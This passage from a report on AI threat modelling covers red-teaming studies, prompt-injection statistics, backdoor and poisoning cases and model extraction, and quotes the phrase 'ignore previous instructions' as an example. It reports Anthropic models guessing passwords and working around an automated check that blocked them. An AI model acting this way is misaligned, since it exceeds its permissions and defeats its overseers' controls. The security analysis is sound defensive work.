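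Sørensen tried the game with 39 university IT students, who played for an hour in groups of seven or eight, although the game is designed for three to six players. Of the 26 who gave feedback, six called it instructive and six thought the rules needed a better explanation. Nobody counted the threats the groups found, so the trial is evidence about the game's appeal and clarity, but not about the quality of the threat lists it produces. Sørensen notes a similar gap in studies of earlier security games. Those studies found that the games led to discussion and greater awareness, but it remained unclear how the games affected a project's security.

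### Personas that steer automated red teaming

Red teaming means testing a running AI system with hostile inputs, so it usually happens later than threat modelling. Developers can automate it by having one language model rewrite harmful requests until another model answers them. The tool RainbowPlus varies the category of harm and the style of attack. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a description of the person making the request.

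The four human-written personas are two "experts", a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. The expert descriptions focus on professional background and behaviour, while the others give details such as age, religion and wealth. In a variant, a language model generates a persona for each request and scores how well the persona suits it, from 0 to 1. The new persona replaces the current one if it scores at least as high.

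The 2025 test targeted only OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 2,000 rewritten prompts for each condition. RainbowPlus alone got unsafe answers to 11% of its prompts, compared with 28% when it used the historical revisionist. The paper's abstract reports improvements of "up to 144.1%". GPT-4o also wrote the prompts and judged the answers, so the result depended heavily on one model.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six models from three families, all now old. GPT-4o was again both the writer and the judge. In the averages below, a higher diversity score means the prompts share fewer words.

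| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Share of prompts that succeeded | Diversity of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

The best improvement fell to 68%, and the two fixed ordinary-user personas now did worse than no persona. Generated expert personas gave the best balance, with more successes and more varied prompts than RainbowPlus alone.

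Deng and colleagues suggest that stated motives and goals make attacks succeed, while personal details mainly make the prompts more varied. That would support starting a persona non grata with motivation and goals. But the experiment did not vary motive separately, since the expert and ordinary personas differed in several ways at once.

The success rate is also a poor measure of coverage. It measures how many attempts worked, not how many of the model's weaknesses they exposed, which makes it closer to precision than to recall. For example, the historical revisionist moves requests into earlier eras, so many of its successes may exploit the same weakness.

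Deng and colleagues also had 11 practitioners write their own personas. All but one wrote about themselves at some point, usually mentioning their hobbies and background, but some were reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as "I". Invented characters, such as a spy who spoke three languages, gave them more distance. Participants who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks, while those who wrote more personas had fewer. These correlations are tentative because the sample was so small, but they suggest that a persona is more useful as a starting point than as a finished attack.

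### Narrow focus and repeatable results

The main objection to invented attackers is that a vivid one can distract a team from a simpler way in. For example, all four misuse cases for the customer who wants a false report go through the assistant. She could instead order an honest report, change the growth figure in a PDF editor and take the result to the bank. No safeguard on the model would stop her, but giving the bank a way to check that a report is genuine might. Similarly, a team absorbed in the contractor's backdoor might never ask whether one customer can open another's dashboard.

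Mead acknowledges that in early trials, people using personas consistently produced only a subset of the threat types, and advises against relying on the method for a comprehensive view. The red-teaming experiments offer weak evidence of the same limitation. With a fixed expert persona, prompts were 16% to 20% less diverse than the baseline in the 2025 test and 2% to 7% less diverse in the 2026 one. These scores measure wording, and differently worded prompts can exploit the same weakness.

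The method's focus is deliberately narrow, which gives people a more manageable problem than simply being told to think like an attacker. Mead reports that people using personas raised fewer false positives than users of other methods, and that different teams found the same types of threat. A company could therefore repeat the exercise after changing its system and have some confidence that a new threat on the list reflects the change rather than a different team.

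The teams are also consistent in what they leave out. If every team overlooks the dashboard, comparing their lists won't reveal the gap. Pooling personas from many people, as Mead did with 108 students, may add attackers that a single team would not have imagined. A team can also review its misuse cases without the persona and ask who else could get the same result with less effort.

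## Which assumptions about ordinary code fail for learned models?

STRIDE, threat trees and invented attackers come from work on ordinary software, in which programmers write the rules the program follows. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data instead. Threat modelling relies on at least seven assumptions that hold fairly well for written rules but fail, completely or in part, for learned models.

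### Instructions and data stay separate

When a team labels an arrow in its diagram "e-mail attachments", it assumes that whatever travels along the arrow is data. The contents may be false or corrupt, but the process at the end of the arrow determines what happens to them. This assumption sometimes fails for ordinary programs too. In SQL injection, a program builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language the query is written in, can then make the database run it.

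David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that security specialists misjudge prompt injection when they treat it as a new version of SQL injection. The centre published his piece, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. Parameterised queries fully prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

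A language model offers no equivalent. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Nothing in that operation distinguishes an instruction from a quotation. Developers can label outside text or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but in David C's view this adds a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application.

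People already plant such lines on real websites. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.09 million suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) got at least four of the six votes. Because the sample included only suspicious pages, this share isn't an estimate for the whole web. After further checks, the researchers used these injections to build 32,187 pairs of test pages, each consisting of an attacked page and a clean copy.

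One possible defence is to have a model look for hidden instructions first. Chen and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to do this, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages. A small detector they trained for the purpose wrongly flagged 1.35% of pages in HTML and up to 7.4% in other text formats. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but obeyed the same injection while carrying out a task.

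A team that thinks of text only as data may still list a hostile PDF as a threat to the e-mail assistant, since PDFs come from outside. The team is more likely to omit the customer record, which reaches the model from the company's own database. But the record contains the customer's words, which crossed the trust boundary between customer and company when the company first stored them.

### The source code reveals the behaviour

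To answer "What are we working on?", a team reads the design documents and, where those are unclear, the code. The code around a learned model describes how to run a calculation, but the model's behaviour depends on weights, often billions of them, that nobody wrote. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, point out that secure code does not guarantee a secure model, because someone may have poisoned the training data.

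Even a developer with the code, the weights and the training data has to learn much of a model's behaviour by observing it. In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for Claude Opus 5. The company used language models to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training, and ran about 3,200 simulated sessions to probe the model. It found that Opus 5 was less likely than three other recent Claude models to voice a suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says the origins of this change are unclear. With ordinary software, an engineer could usually compare two versions of the code and find the lines responsible.

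A backdoor is even harder to find, because its maker wants it to stay hidden. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which gives guidance for security reviews at Microsoft, describes an outside company that trains a model for a client and tampers with the data so that the model classifies a certain virus as harmless. If the model gets every other file right, it will do well on any test that doesn't include that virus. By the time the client discovers the backdoor, the harm has already happened, and the client can no longer trust the model or any data from that supplier. The paper recommends training sensitive models in-house, which is hardly realistic for the small firm that owns the e-mail assistant.

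Attackers can also reach training data through a third party. In another case from Marshall and colleagues, a company trains a model on oil-futures data from a trusted website, and an attacker uses SQL injection to break into the website and change the figures. Like the contractor's labelling tool, the website won't appear on a diagram of just the running system, so a team that checks only that diagram will miss the threat. Marshall and colleagues therefore have reviewers ask, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?"

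### An attack needs a defect

Threat trees mostly point analysts to flaws such as a missing check, a weak password or an unencrypted channel. *TRACE* (2026), a survey and proposal for threat modelling in decentralised organisations, describes each STRIDE type as the violation of a desired property, such as integrity or authorisation. It criticises STRIDE for omitting who the actor is and whether the action was authorised.

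An attacker can evade a model even when no part of it is broken. Every classifier makes mistakes on some inputs, and the attacker looks for one that anyone may submit. The model processes that input normally and gives the wrong answer. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because someone has shone a certain colour of light on it.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection exploit language models' skill at following requests in ordinary language. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine mentions the "grandma" attack, in which a user manipulates a chatbot with a grandmother persona to get harmful answers or malicious code, and attributes prompt injection to a conscious choice of functionality over security. The same choice arises with the e-mail assistant, because an order is a request written in an e-mail, and an assistant that ignored every request in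 its incoming text would be useless.

In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes families of attack that often worked across scenarios and across models from different developers. This may be because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

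A reviewer who asks what is broken for each entry is likely to drop these attacks from the list, because they may work even when nothing is broken.

### Engineers can find a flaw and patch it

With ordinary software, a team often responds to a threat on its list by filing a bug. A bug has a location, and the engineer who fixes it can check that the attack no longer works. SQL injection followed this course, though slowly. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

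Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried to prevent prompt injection in a chatbot much like the e-mail assistant. It ran on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' e-mails. They sent it 50 hostile prompts three times each. Some of these split an instruction into fragments and scattered them through a harmless e-mail, and the model put the fragments back together. At first, 80% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then removed markup from incoming documents and enclosed each e-mail in labels identifying it as a user's message, and the rate fell to 15%. But the second round apparently reused the same prompts, so an attacker who had studied the new defence may succeed more often.

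Attacks written for a particular model can succeed far more often than known ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks in a simulated office and testing them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking systems, which they were not designed for. The developers had made the model resistant to certain attacks without removing the underlying weakness. David C similarly warns against filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

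The weakness is also hard to locate. In Anthropic's browser tests without added safeguards, 29.7% of attempted attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. When the models operated a computer's graphical interface, the order reversed, with 0.82% for Mythos 5 and 2.25% for Sonnet 5. Replacing one model with another may therefore make one part of a company's system safer and another part less safe, even if the company's own code stays the same.

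The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved with a newer result from Anthropic, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Two safeguards were switched on, one that inspects incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and 11 of the 129 scenarios had at least one successful attack. The model itself was therefore still vulnerable, and the safeguards stopped the remaining attacks in this test.

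This fits David C's advice. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what they can do. He passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For the e-mail assistant, that means the restriction in the earlier attack tree, which lets the report writer open only the records of the customer who placed the order. If a team lists prompt injection as "fixed" after changing the wording or model, the list gives them no reason to add that restriction.

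### A threat is either possible or impossible

Teams usually decide whether a threat applies and then whether a safeguard prevents it. With a learned model, the same attack may fail on one attempt and work on the next, because many systems choose each token with some randomness. The opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that specialists can offer only statistical assurance about such systems, with a lot of uncertainty.

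Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent, an attack that works one time in a hundred has a better than even chance of working at least once in 69 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100 (1 − 0.99^100). A customer could easily send that many e-mails.

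Measured success rates also rise with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The table uses results from CAISI's and Anthropic's tests, as well as figures for an older model from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The fourth column applies the formula to the average success rate for a single attempt.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
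|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hijacking tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Gray Swan attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Newer Gray Swan attacks, Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2% |
| 40 coding scenarios, Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

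The formula overestimates because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, where attacks always succeed in 2 scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 98, the average success rate stays at 2% however often the attacker tries. In the coding tests, the attacker would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios if attempts were independent, but it broke only 13. A team would therefore learn more from the success rate for its own system than from an average over many systems.

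However, the formula assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. Chen and colleagues built an automated attacker that learns from them. After each failed attempt, one program checks which parts of the goal the attack missed, a "critic" identifies why the agent resisted, and a "generator" rewrites the injection. This raised the injections' success rate from a few percent of tasks to an average of 78.79% across the target agents, with a maximum of 95.41%.

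That attacker could examine the agent's behaviour in detail and reset the system after each attempt, whereas someone writing to the e-mail assistant would see only the replies. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack.

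Low success rates also matter when one attack reaches many victims. If an instruction planted on a public web page works on 1% of visits by agents, 10,000 visits produce about 100 successes with no further effort from the attacker. A test in which every attack fails also doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The 129 browser scenarios had ten attempts each. Even if those 1,290 attempts were independent and all failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.23%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

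An average can also hide differences in harm. The 57% in CAISI's test covers five tasks, which range between sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger and stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI warns that a low success rate for data theft is no reason to ignore it. A list that records only "possible" or "prevented" leaves out these numbers. Anyone who scores the list also has to decide how often an attack must work before the entry counts as valid.

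### Access control protects secrets

To check for information disclosure, a team asks who may open each data store and who could intercept each data flow, and moves on if only authorized people can. Marshall and colleagues point out that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to a model. The attacker asks questions that any customer may ask and learns something from the combined answers.

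Copying a simple model takes only algebra. Suppose a bank's model takes 20 numbers about an applicant, x₁ to x₂₀, and returns the probability p that the applicant will repay a loan. If it is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The bank keeps b and the 20 weights secret. Someone who enters zero for every number can calculate b from the answer. Entering 1 for the first number and zero for the rest gives b + w₁, and therefore w₁. Repeating this for each of the other 19 numbers gives the attacker the whole model after 21 permitted queries. Marshall and colleagues call this method "equation solving" and suggest returning rounded probabilities, since most legitimate users don't need many decimal places.

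A large language model has far too many weights for anyone to recover them this way. Someone who wants to copy the model can instead train a second model on its answers. The second model imitates the first one's behaviour, but this does not reveal the first one's weights.

Queries can also reveal training data. Marshall and colleagues cite research in which outsiders predicted a hospital patient's main procedure from attributes such as age, gender and hospital. That research predates today's language models, but Moia and colleagues cite studies showing that these models also memorise some of their training data. They warn that a model trained further on a company's own files may repeat personal details or the keys programs use to access other services.

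File permissions don't carry over into a model's weights. If a company trains one model on the files of 500 customers, anyone allowed to query the model has some chance of extracting any customer's data, even if each file had its own access rule. A team that checks only the file permissions could mark every information-disclosure pair as safe and miss this risk.

Departments can also miss the threat when each leaves it to another. Marshall and colleagues class the discovery that a record was in the training data as a privacy issue, which a company's privacy staff would handle. After reading the results for the e-mail assistant, one of the company's developers told Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues that the team on its own would not have noticed data leakage through cloud services.

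### A component does only what its caller asks

A data flow diagram has a fixed set of arrows. An ordinary process sends data only along those arrows unless someone has tampered with it, so a team can stop after checking the e-mail assistant's 27 flows. An agent chooses its next step as it runs, and each tool it can use could add a flow that the diagram doesn't show.

Anthropic found several examples while monitoring its own use of Opus 5 and earlier versions of it. One version accidentally lost its login to a service, tried common passwords and then got in by another route that someone had left open. When an automated check wrongly blocked its work, a version ran the check on its own computer to find what triggered the block, then worked around it. In a training episode, a user asked only for an explanation of some code, but the model also fixed a bug, editing a shared component and adding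 six tests. It told the user what it had done and offered to undo it.

Anthropic saw attempts to get round safety checks or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At a rate just below that, a company whose agents produce a million outputs a day would see almost 100 attempts daily.

Nobody attacked the model in these cases, so strictly they belong to safety engineering and not to a threat list. They still matter to threat modelling because an attacker may be able to trigger anything an agent can do. If the developers of the e-mail assistant give the report writer a general tool for sending e-mail, a planted instruction could make the tool send a record to any address, even though the diagram shows only one outgoing flow, "customer reports". OWASP calls this problem excessive agency, and none of the three AI-specific methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied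 produced a threat in that category.

### How far STRIDE stretches

All seven assumptions still hold for much of an AI system. In the e-mail assistant, the four model-assisted processes and the flows in and out of them make up at most 15 of the 46 elements. A team can use the standard STRIDE table unchanged for the other 31 or more. Marshall and colleagues wrote in 2019 that breaking into the software beneath a model was still easier than attacking the model directly. That is less obviously true now that an attack can be one sentence in an e-mail, but a flaw in the customer database could still expose every record at once.

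Diagrams also remain useful for the parts that learn. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) discusses a Microsoft scenario in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reports a normal scan as abnormal. Microsoft wrote that the attacker needed no special privileges. Shostack diagrammed the system and found that an attacker who alters a copy of the image needs privileges to put it back into the hospital's image store. He also counts the alteration as ordinary tampering.

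Microsoft's advice to change one's view of trust boundaries puzzled Shostack, because a team that includes its training data in the threat model diagram will find those boundaries anyway. Including the data addresses part of the problem with relying on source code, since it shows who supplies the data, but it doesn't help anyone see a backdoor in the finished model. His later sketches in *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* (Shostack + Friends Blog) place prompt injection and model theft on a diagram in the same way.

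The disagreement is mainly about STRIDE's six types. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) argues that it is difficult to use STRIDE to identify the risks of machine learning and language models, which came into practical use long after STRIDE. But in *SecMLOps* (2026), an engineer, an architect and a data scientist use STRIDE to examine a machine-learning system element by element and produce a full table of threats. The engineer estimates how likely each threat is from known attack patterns, so the result depends on which patterns the engineer knows. Shostack would not expect a STRIDE analysis to find attacks like the X-ray one unless the analysts had special training. In 2020 he left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or create a new scheme.

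Stretching the categories to cover prompt injection is useful but has limits. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz extend elevation of privilege to include getting past a model's restrictions. Using this broader definition, they identified injection through customers' e-mails as a likely threat before they tested their chatbot. The label also suggests reducing the assistant's privileges, which is a sensible remedy because the sender of the e-mail acts with those privileges.

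However, one of the three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied to the e-mail assistant was also based on STRIDE, with attacks such as evasion and model extraction added, and it produced no prompt-injection threats. It had a category that could have covered prompt injection, but its catalogue didn't include the attack. The other two methods found prompt injection in all four model-assisted processes. One includes the attack among its categories, and the other uses outside catalogues of AI attacks.

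Copying a model through permitted queries, known as model extraction, fits traditional threat categories less well. Marshall and colleagues give each AI attack a "traditional parallel", and for this one they suggest read-only tampering with system data and targeted information disclosure, followed by a question mark. Disclosure is the better match, because an attack that only reads data doesn't tamper with it. The STRIDE-based method did cover model extraction in the e-mail assistant, so a method can list an attack that its categories fit poorly.

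An analyst who follows the usual tree for information disclosure will look for an eavesdropper, weak encryption or a missing permission, and will find none of them, because the attacker is entitled to see every report. The harm comes from the number of queries, and a data flow diagram doesn't normally show how often anyone uses a flow.

In both tests, STRIDE had a category for the attack, but someone had to know about the attack first, as with attack trees and personas. A catalogue can supply that knowledge. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack compares STRIDE with the Berryville Institute's list of 78 machine-learning risks, which he considers more like a library than a checklist or a prompt.

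## How have checklists been rebuilt for AI systems?

Since about 2019, researchers and companies have adapted threat-modelling checklists so that a team needs less prior knowledge of attacks on AI. In some versions, the team works through assets, stages of development or layers of software instead of the elements of a data flow diagram. Others keep the diagram and add a catalogue of attacks or a seventh threat type.

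### The early lists

Marshall and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidance for security reviews of products that are built around AI or that rely on an AI service. The second group would include the e-mail assistant. In 2020, the Berryville Institute listed 78 risks by dividing a generic machine-learning system into its components, and picked out a top ten. Its second analysis, published in 2024, listed 81 risks for large language models.

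*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) points out that Microsoft sorted failures into intentional and unintentional ones and matched the intentional ones to published attacks, but did not define the security properties a learned model should have. A reviewer can check a system against the list of attacks but gets little help in working out what else could go wrong.

### STRIDE-AI: how each asset can fail

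Mauri and Damiani start from assets, the things that a project creates or uses, from its first requirements to the maintenance of the finished model. They sort these into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. They divide data into seven kinds: requirements, raw data, labelled data, validation data, augmented data, test cases held back for later checks, and the model's outputs.

The team asks how each asset could fail, a question borrowed from safety engineering. The failures can be subtle. For example, developers often stop training when errors on the validation data start to rise, so an attacker who alters even one validation record may be able to end training early.

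The team then decides which security property each failure would violate. Every property corresponds to one STRIDE type.

| Property | Meaning for a learned model | STRIDE type |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The output verifiably came from the model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised people cannot change or add to information used or produced during the model's life | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
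| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised people can submit inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality more exactly for training data. They compare a model trained on the original data with one trained on the same data after one record has been replaced by a random one. The data are confidential if someone who observes the first model in use can infer no more about the original record than by observing the second. A nearest-neighbour model, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, fails this test because the deployed model contains its training data.

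Their worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures for a solar energy company. Cards at the power stations collect sensor readings and sign them digitally. The company adds labels and sends the labelled data to an outside platform, which trains the model.

Labelled data fail if someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. These failures compromise authenticity and integrity, so the team considers spoofing and tampering. A spoofing attacker could pose as the company to the training platform, or as the platform to the company. A tampering attacker could add false readings or switch the labels on real ones.

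The team then checks these routes against existing safeguards. The signatures rule out false readings, because a reading that did not come from a card would have no signature. They do not protect the labels, which the company adds after the cards sign the readings. An attacker inside the company's platform could therefore label readings from failing equipment as normal without invalidating any signatures.

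Finally, the team sets priorities with DREAD, which averages five ratings: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering scores 4.4 out of 10 and spoofing 4.0, which both count as "medium". Mauri and Damiani use DREAD only for a quick first estimate, since the ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent.

The example also has gaps. Its simplified tree for tampering omits deletion, although deletion is one of the listed failures for labelled data. Signatures on individual readings would not reveal that some were missing unless the cards also numbered them. None of the system's nine data assets, not even the model's parameters, is assigned the property of confidentiality, so the final table contains no information disclosure threats. The company may have had little to hide, but the threats found depend on which properties the analyst picks for each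 asset.

For the e-mail assistant, this approach would lead a team to the contractor's labelling tool, but it handles the hidden line in a customer's PDF badly. The customer is authorised to submit the file and to receive the report, so integrity and authorisation both hold. The report comes from the model and isn't random noise. If it contains another customer's figures, those figures were part of the model's input, which the definition of confidentiality does not protect. A team could identify the leak only by stretching one of the definitions.

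In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) object that Mauri and Damiani use a non-standard diagram and don't clearly explain how the threats follow from it. They also consider failure analysis hard for security staff who don't know safety engineering. They keep ordinary STRIDE and change how the team draws the model.

The drawing determines which threats the team considers. Some earlier studies drew the model as an outside party, which in the standard table has only spoofing and repudiation. A team that does this never considers whether someone could alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi draw the company's model storage as a data store, which adds tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They draw data preparation, training, tuning and performance monitoring as processes, each with all six threat types. In their healthcare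 example, the learned parts consist of four processes, one store and nine flows, which give up to 54 pairs of element and threat. But they assume that the owner develops the model in-house, whereas the e-mail assistant's owner could draw the same diagram but would know little about what happens in each part.

A different method from 2026 is also called STRIDE-AI. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz leave out the asset analysis and give the six types new meanings:

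- Spoofing: a fake service imitates a trusted model to collect users' prompts.
- Tampering: someone poisons the data or the model.
- Repudiation: missing records make it impossible to trace an output to its source.
- Information disclosure: someone recovers training data through queries.
- Denial of service: specially designed inputs use up computing power.
- Elevation of privilege: someone gets past the model's restrictions.

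A team that used only these meanings would miss some ordinary threats, such as a competitor who writes to the assistant under a customer's name, so it would also have to go through the old list.

### ADMIn: attacks on data, model and input

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, argue that an analysis of assets suits developers better than organisations that buy AI software. They start from attacks instead, which they collected from the research literature and sorted by target:

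- Data: stealing them or poisoning them.
- Model: corrupting its logic, learning the rules it enforces, or copying it.
- Input: prompt injection, denial of service, evasion, or intercepting what goes in and out.

The team starts with a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, with ten processes from gathering requirements to monitoring the finished model. It removes any processes the project did not use, adds any that are missing, and then lists the attacks that apply at each process. It can also assign each attack to a STRIDE type.

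Kumar and colleagues tried this with the developers of two image-recognition systems, an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals and a system that finds potholes. The team ruled out theft for the app because its data and code are public, but an attacker could poison the public photo collection that supplies its training data. The pothole system has private data in the cloud, so theft counted as a threat. Its developers dismissed interception because they trusted their cloud provider, and denial of service because only known clients could use the system. These assumptions would fail if the provider or a client were compromised.

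Removing unused processes from the diagram can also hide a weakness. Neither project evaluated its model after release, so both teams deleted that process. But a project that skips this evaluation may not notice that someone has poisoned its model. A team would do better to keep the process in the diagram and mark it as missing.

The standard diagram also has no place for an agent's tools or memory. A team working on the e-mail assistant would find prompt injection at the input, because ADMIn lists it, but would have to work out for itself that the attack could end in a message to the wrong customer.

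### ThreatFinderAI: a diagram linked to catalogues

With STRIDE-AI and ADMIn, analysts match threats to the system by hand. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates this step. The user draws the system with 72 symbols, each standing for a type of AI asset, such as training data or a model. The tool reads the assets from the drawing and looks them up in three catalogues: a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS. The combined collection contains 96 threats.

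The full procedure has seven steps. The user states what most needs protection, draws a diagram of the system, lets the tool extract the assets, receives suggested threats, selects the relevant ones, looks up countermeasures and, if useful, estimates the remaining financial risk. The diagram should include data collection even when a supplier trained the model, because an attack could begin at that stage.

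In a case study, a law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The user chose the confidentiality of customer data as the goal. The tool found ten assets and showed the four relevant to this goal. The user focused on customer information, which had six suggested threats, and removed the three that arise only during model development. One of the remaining threats was theft from the customer database, which the firm already knew about. The other two were customer data leaking through the prompt and sensitive material appearing in the letter.

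One of the four displayed assets was a set of case files from an outside service. The user excluded them because the firm would not suffer directly if they leaked. As with eSTRIDE, focusing on valued assets can hide where an attack begins. Someone who could add to a case file might plant an instruction that makes the model alter the letter or, if it could look up other customers, include their data.

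The financial step also needs care, because a precise figure in francs can make a rough guess look like a measurement. The experts estimated that the firm would lose customers over a data leak at most five times in ten years, at a cost of up to 500,000 Swiss francs each time, or 2.5 million in all. The tool's "pessimistic" result was 2.67 million. Its results for fines and legal disputes also exceeded the product of the experts' upper limits. The experts were only 90% or 95% confident in their ranges, and the simulation allows for rare, very large losses, which may explain part of the difference.

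*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for privacy. It combines LINDDUN, an established checklist of seven types of privacy threat, with a collection of attacks on learned models drawn from about 30 sources. For each data flow, a program finds the seven passages closest in meaning to the team's description of the flow and passes them to a language model, which writes the threats. The threats listed therefore depend on how the team describes the flow. If the team describes it only as "customer e-mails", the program may not retrieve a passage about recovering training data, even if the company later trains a model on those e-mails.

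### What the catalogues contain

ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE arranges it like its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A "tactic" is a goal the attacker has during an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. MITRE draws on real attacks, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. ATLAS has 84 techniques, according to a July 2026 guide by Augment Code, a company that sells AI coding tools.

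OWASP's lists are much shorter because they are meant to set priorities. The 2026 list for language-model applications covers prompt injection, excessive agency, hidden context (a new entry), sensitive information disclosure, supply chains, data and model poisoning, improper handling of outputs, weaknesses in document retrieval, misinformation and unlimited use of computing resources.

A separate OWASP top ten for agents, also labelled 2026, covers:

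- hijacking of an agent's goals
- misuse of its tools
- abuse of identities and privileges
- compromised suppliers
- unexpected execution of code
- poisoning of memory or context
- insecure messages between agents
- failures that spread from one agent to others
- exploitation of people's trust in an agent
- rogue agents

OWASP's top ten for agents followed its longer list of 15 threats to agents, and fills some gaps in the language-model list. For example, an attacker who plants a false note in an agent's memory today may influence a task next month, so the team should treat that memory as a data store that outsiders can write to.

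An attack usually enters a catalogue only after someone has carried it out or described it. Mauri and Damiani's 2021 table of known attacks doesn't include prompt injection. Kumar and colleagues included it in 2024 and called it relatively new. A team that checked its system against every row of the 2021 table could still have missed prompt injection, which is now the first entry on OWASP's list.

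Even a current catalogue doesn't show a team where an attack could work in its own system. Prompt injection already topped OWASP's list when researchers disclosed EchoLeak in 2025. Augment Code describes EchoLeak as an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could extract internal files without the user clicking on anything. The type of attack was well known, but someone still had to find the route through Copilot. Similarly, no catalogue records that the e-mail assistant's report writer can open other customers' files.

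Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz similarly criticise ATLAS for having no steps for carrying out an assessment, and the OWASP list for lacking a method that covers the system's whole life. A team can still use a catalogue to look for attacks it doesn't list. For example, the team could take the tactic of stealing data, ignore the listed techniques and ask what in its own system would let a stranger steal data. The search then depends on how well the team knows its system, much as it does with an attack tree.

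### MAESTRO: seven layers of an agent system

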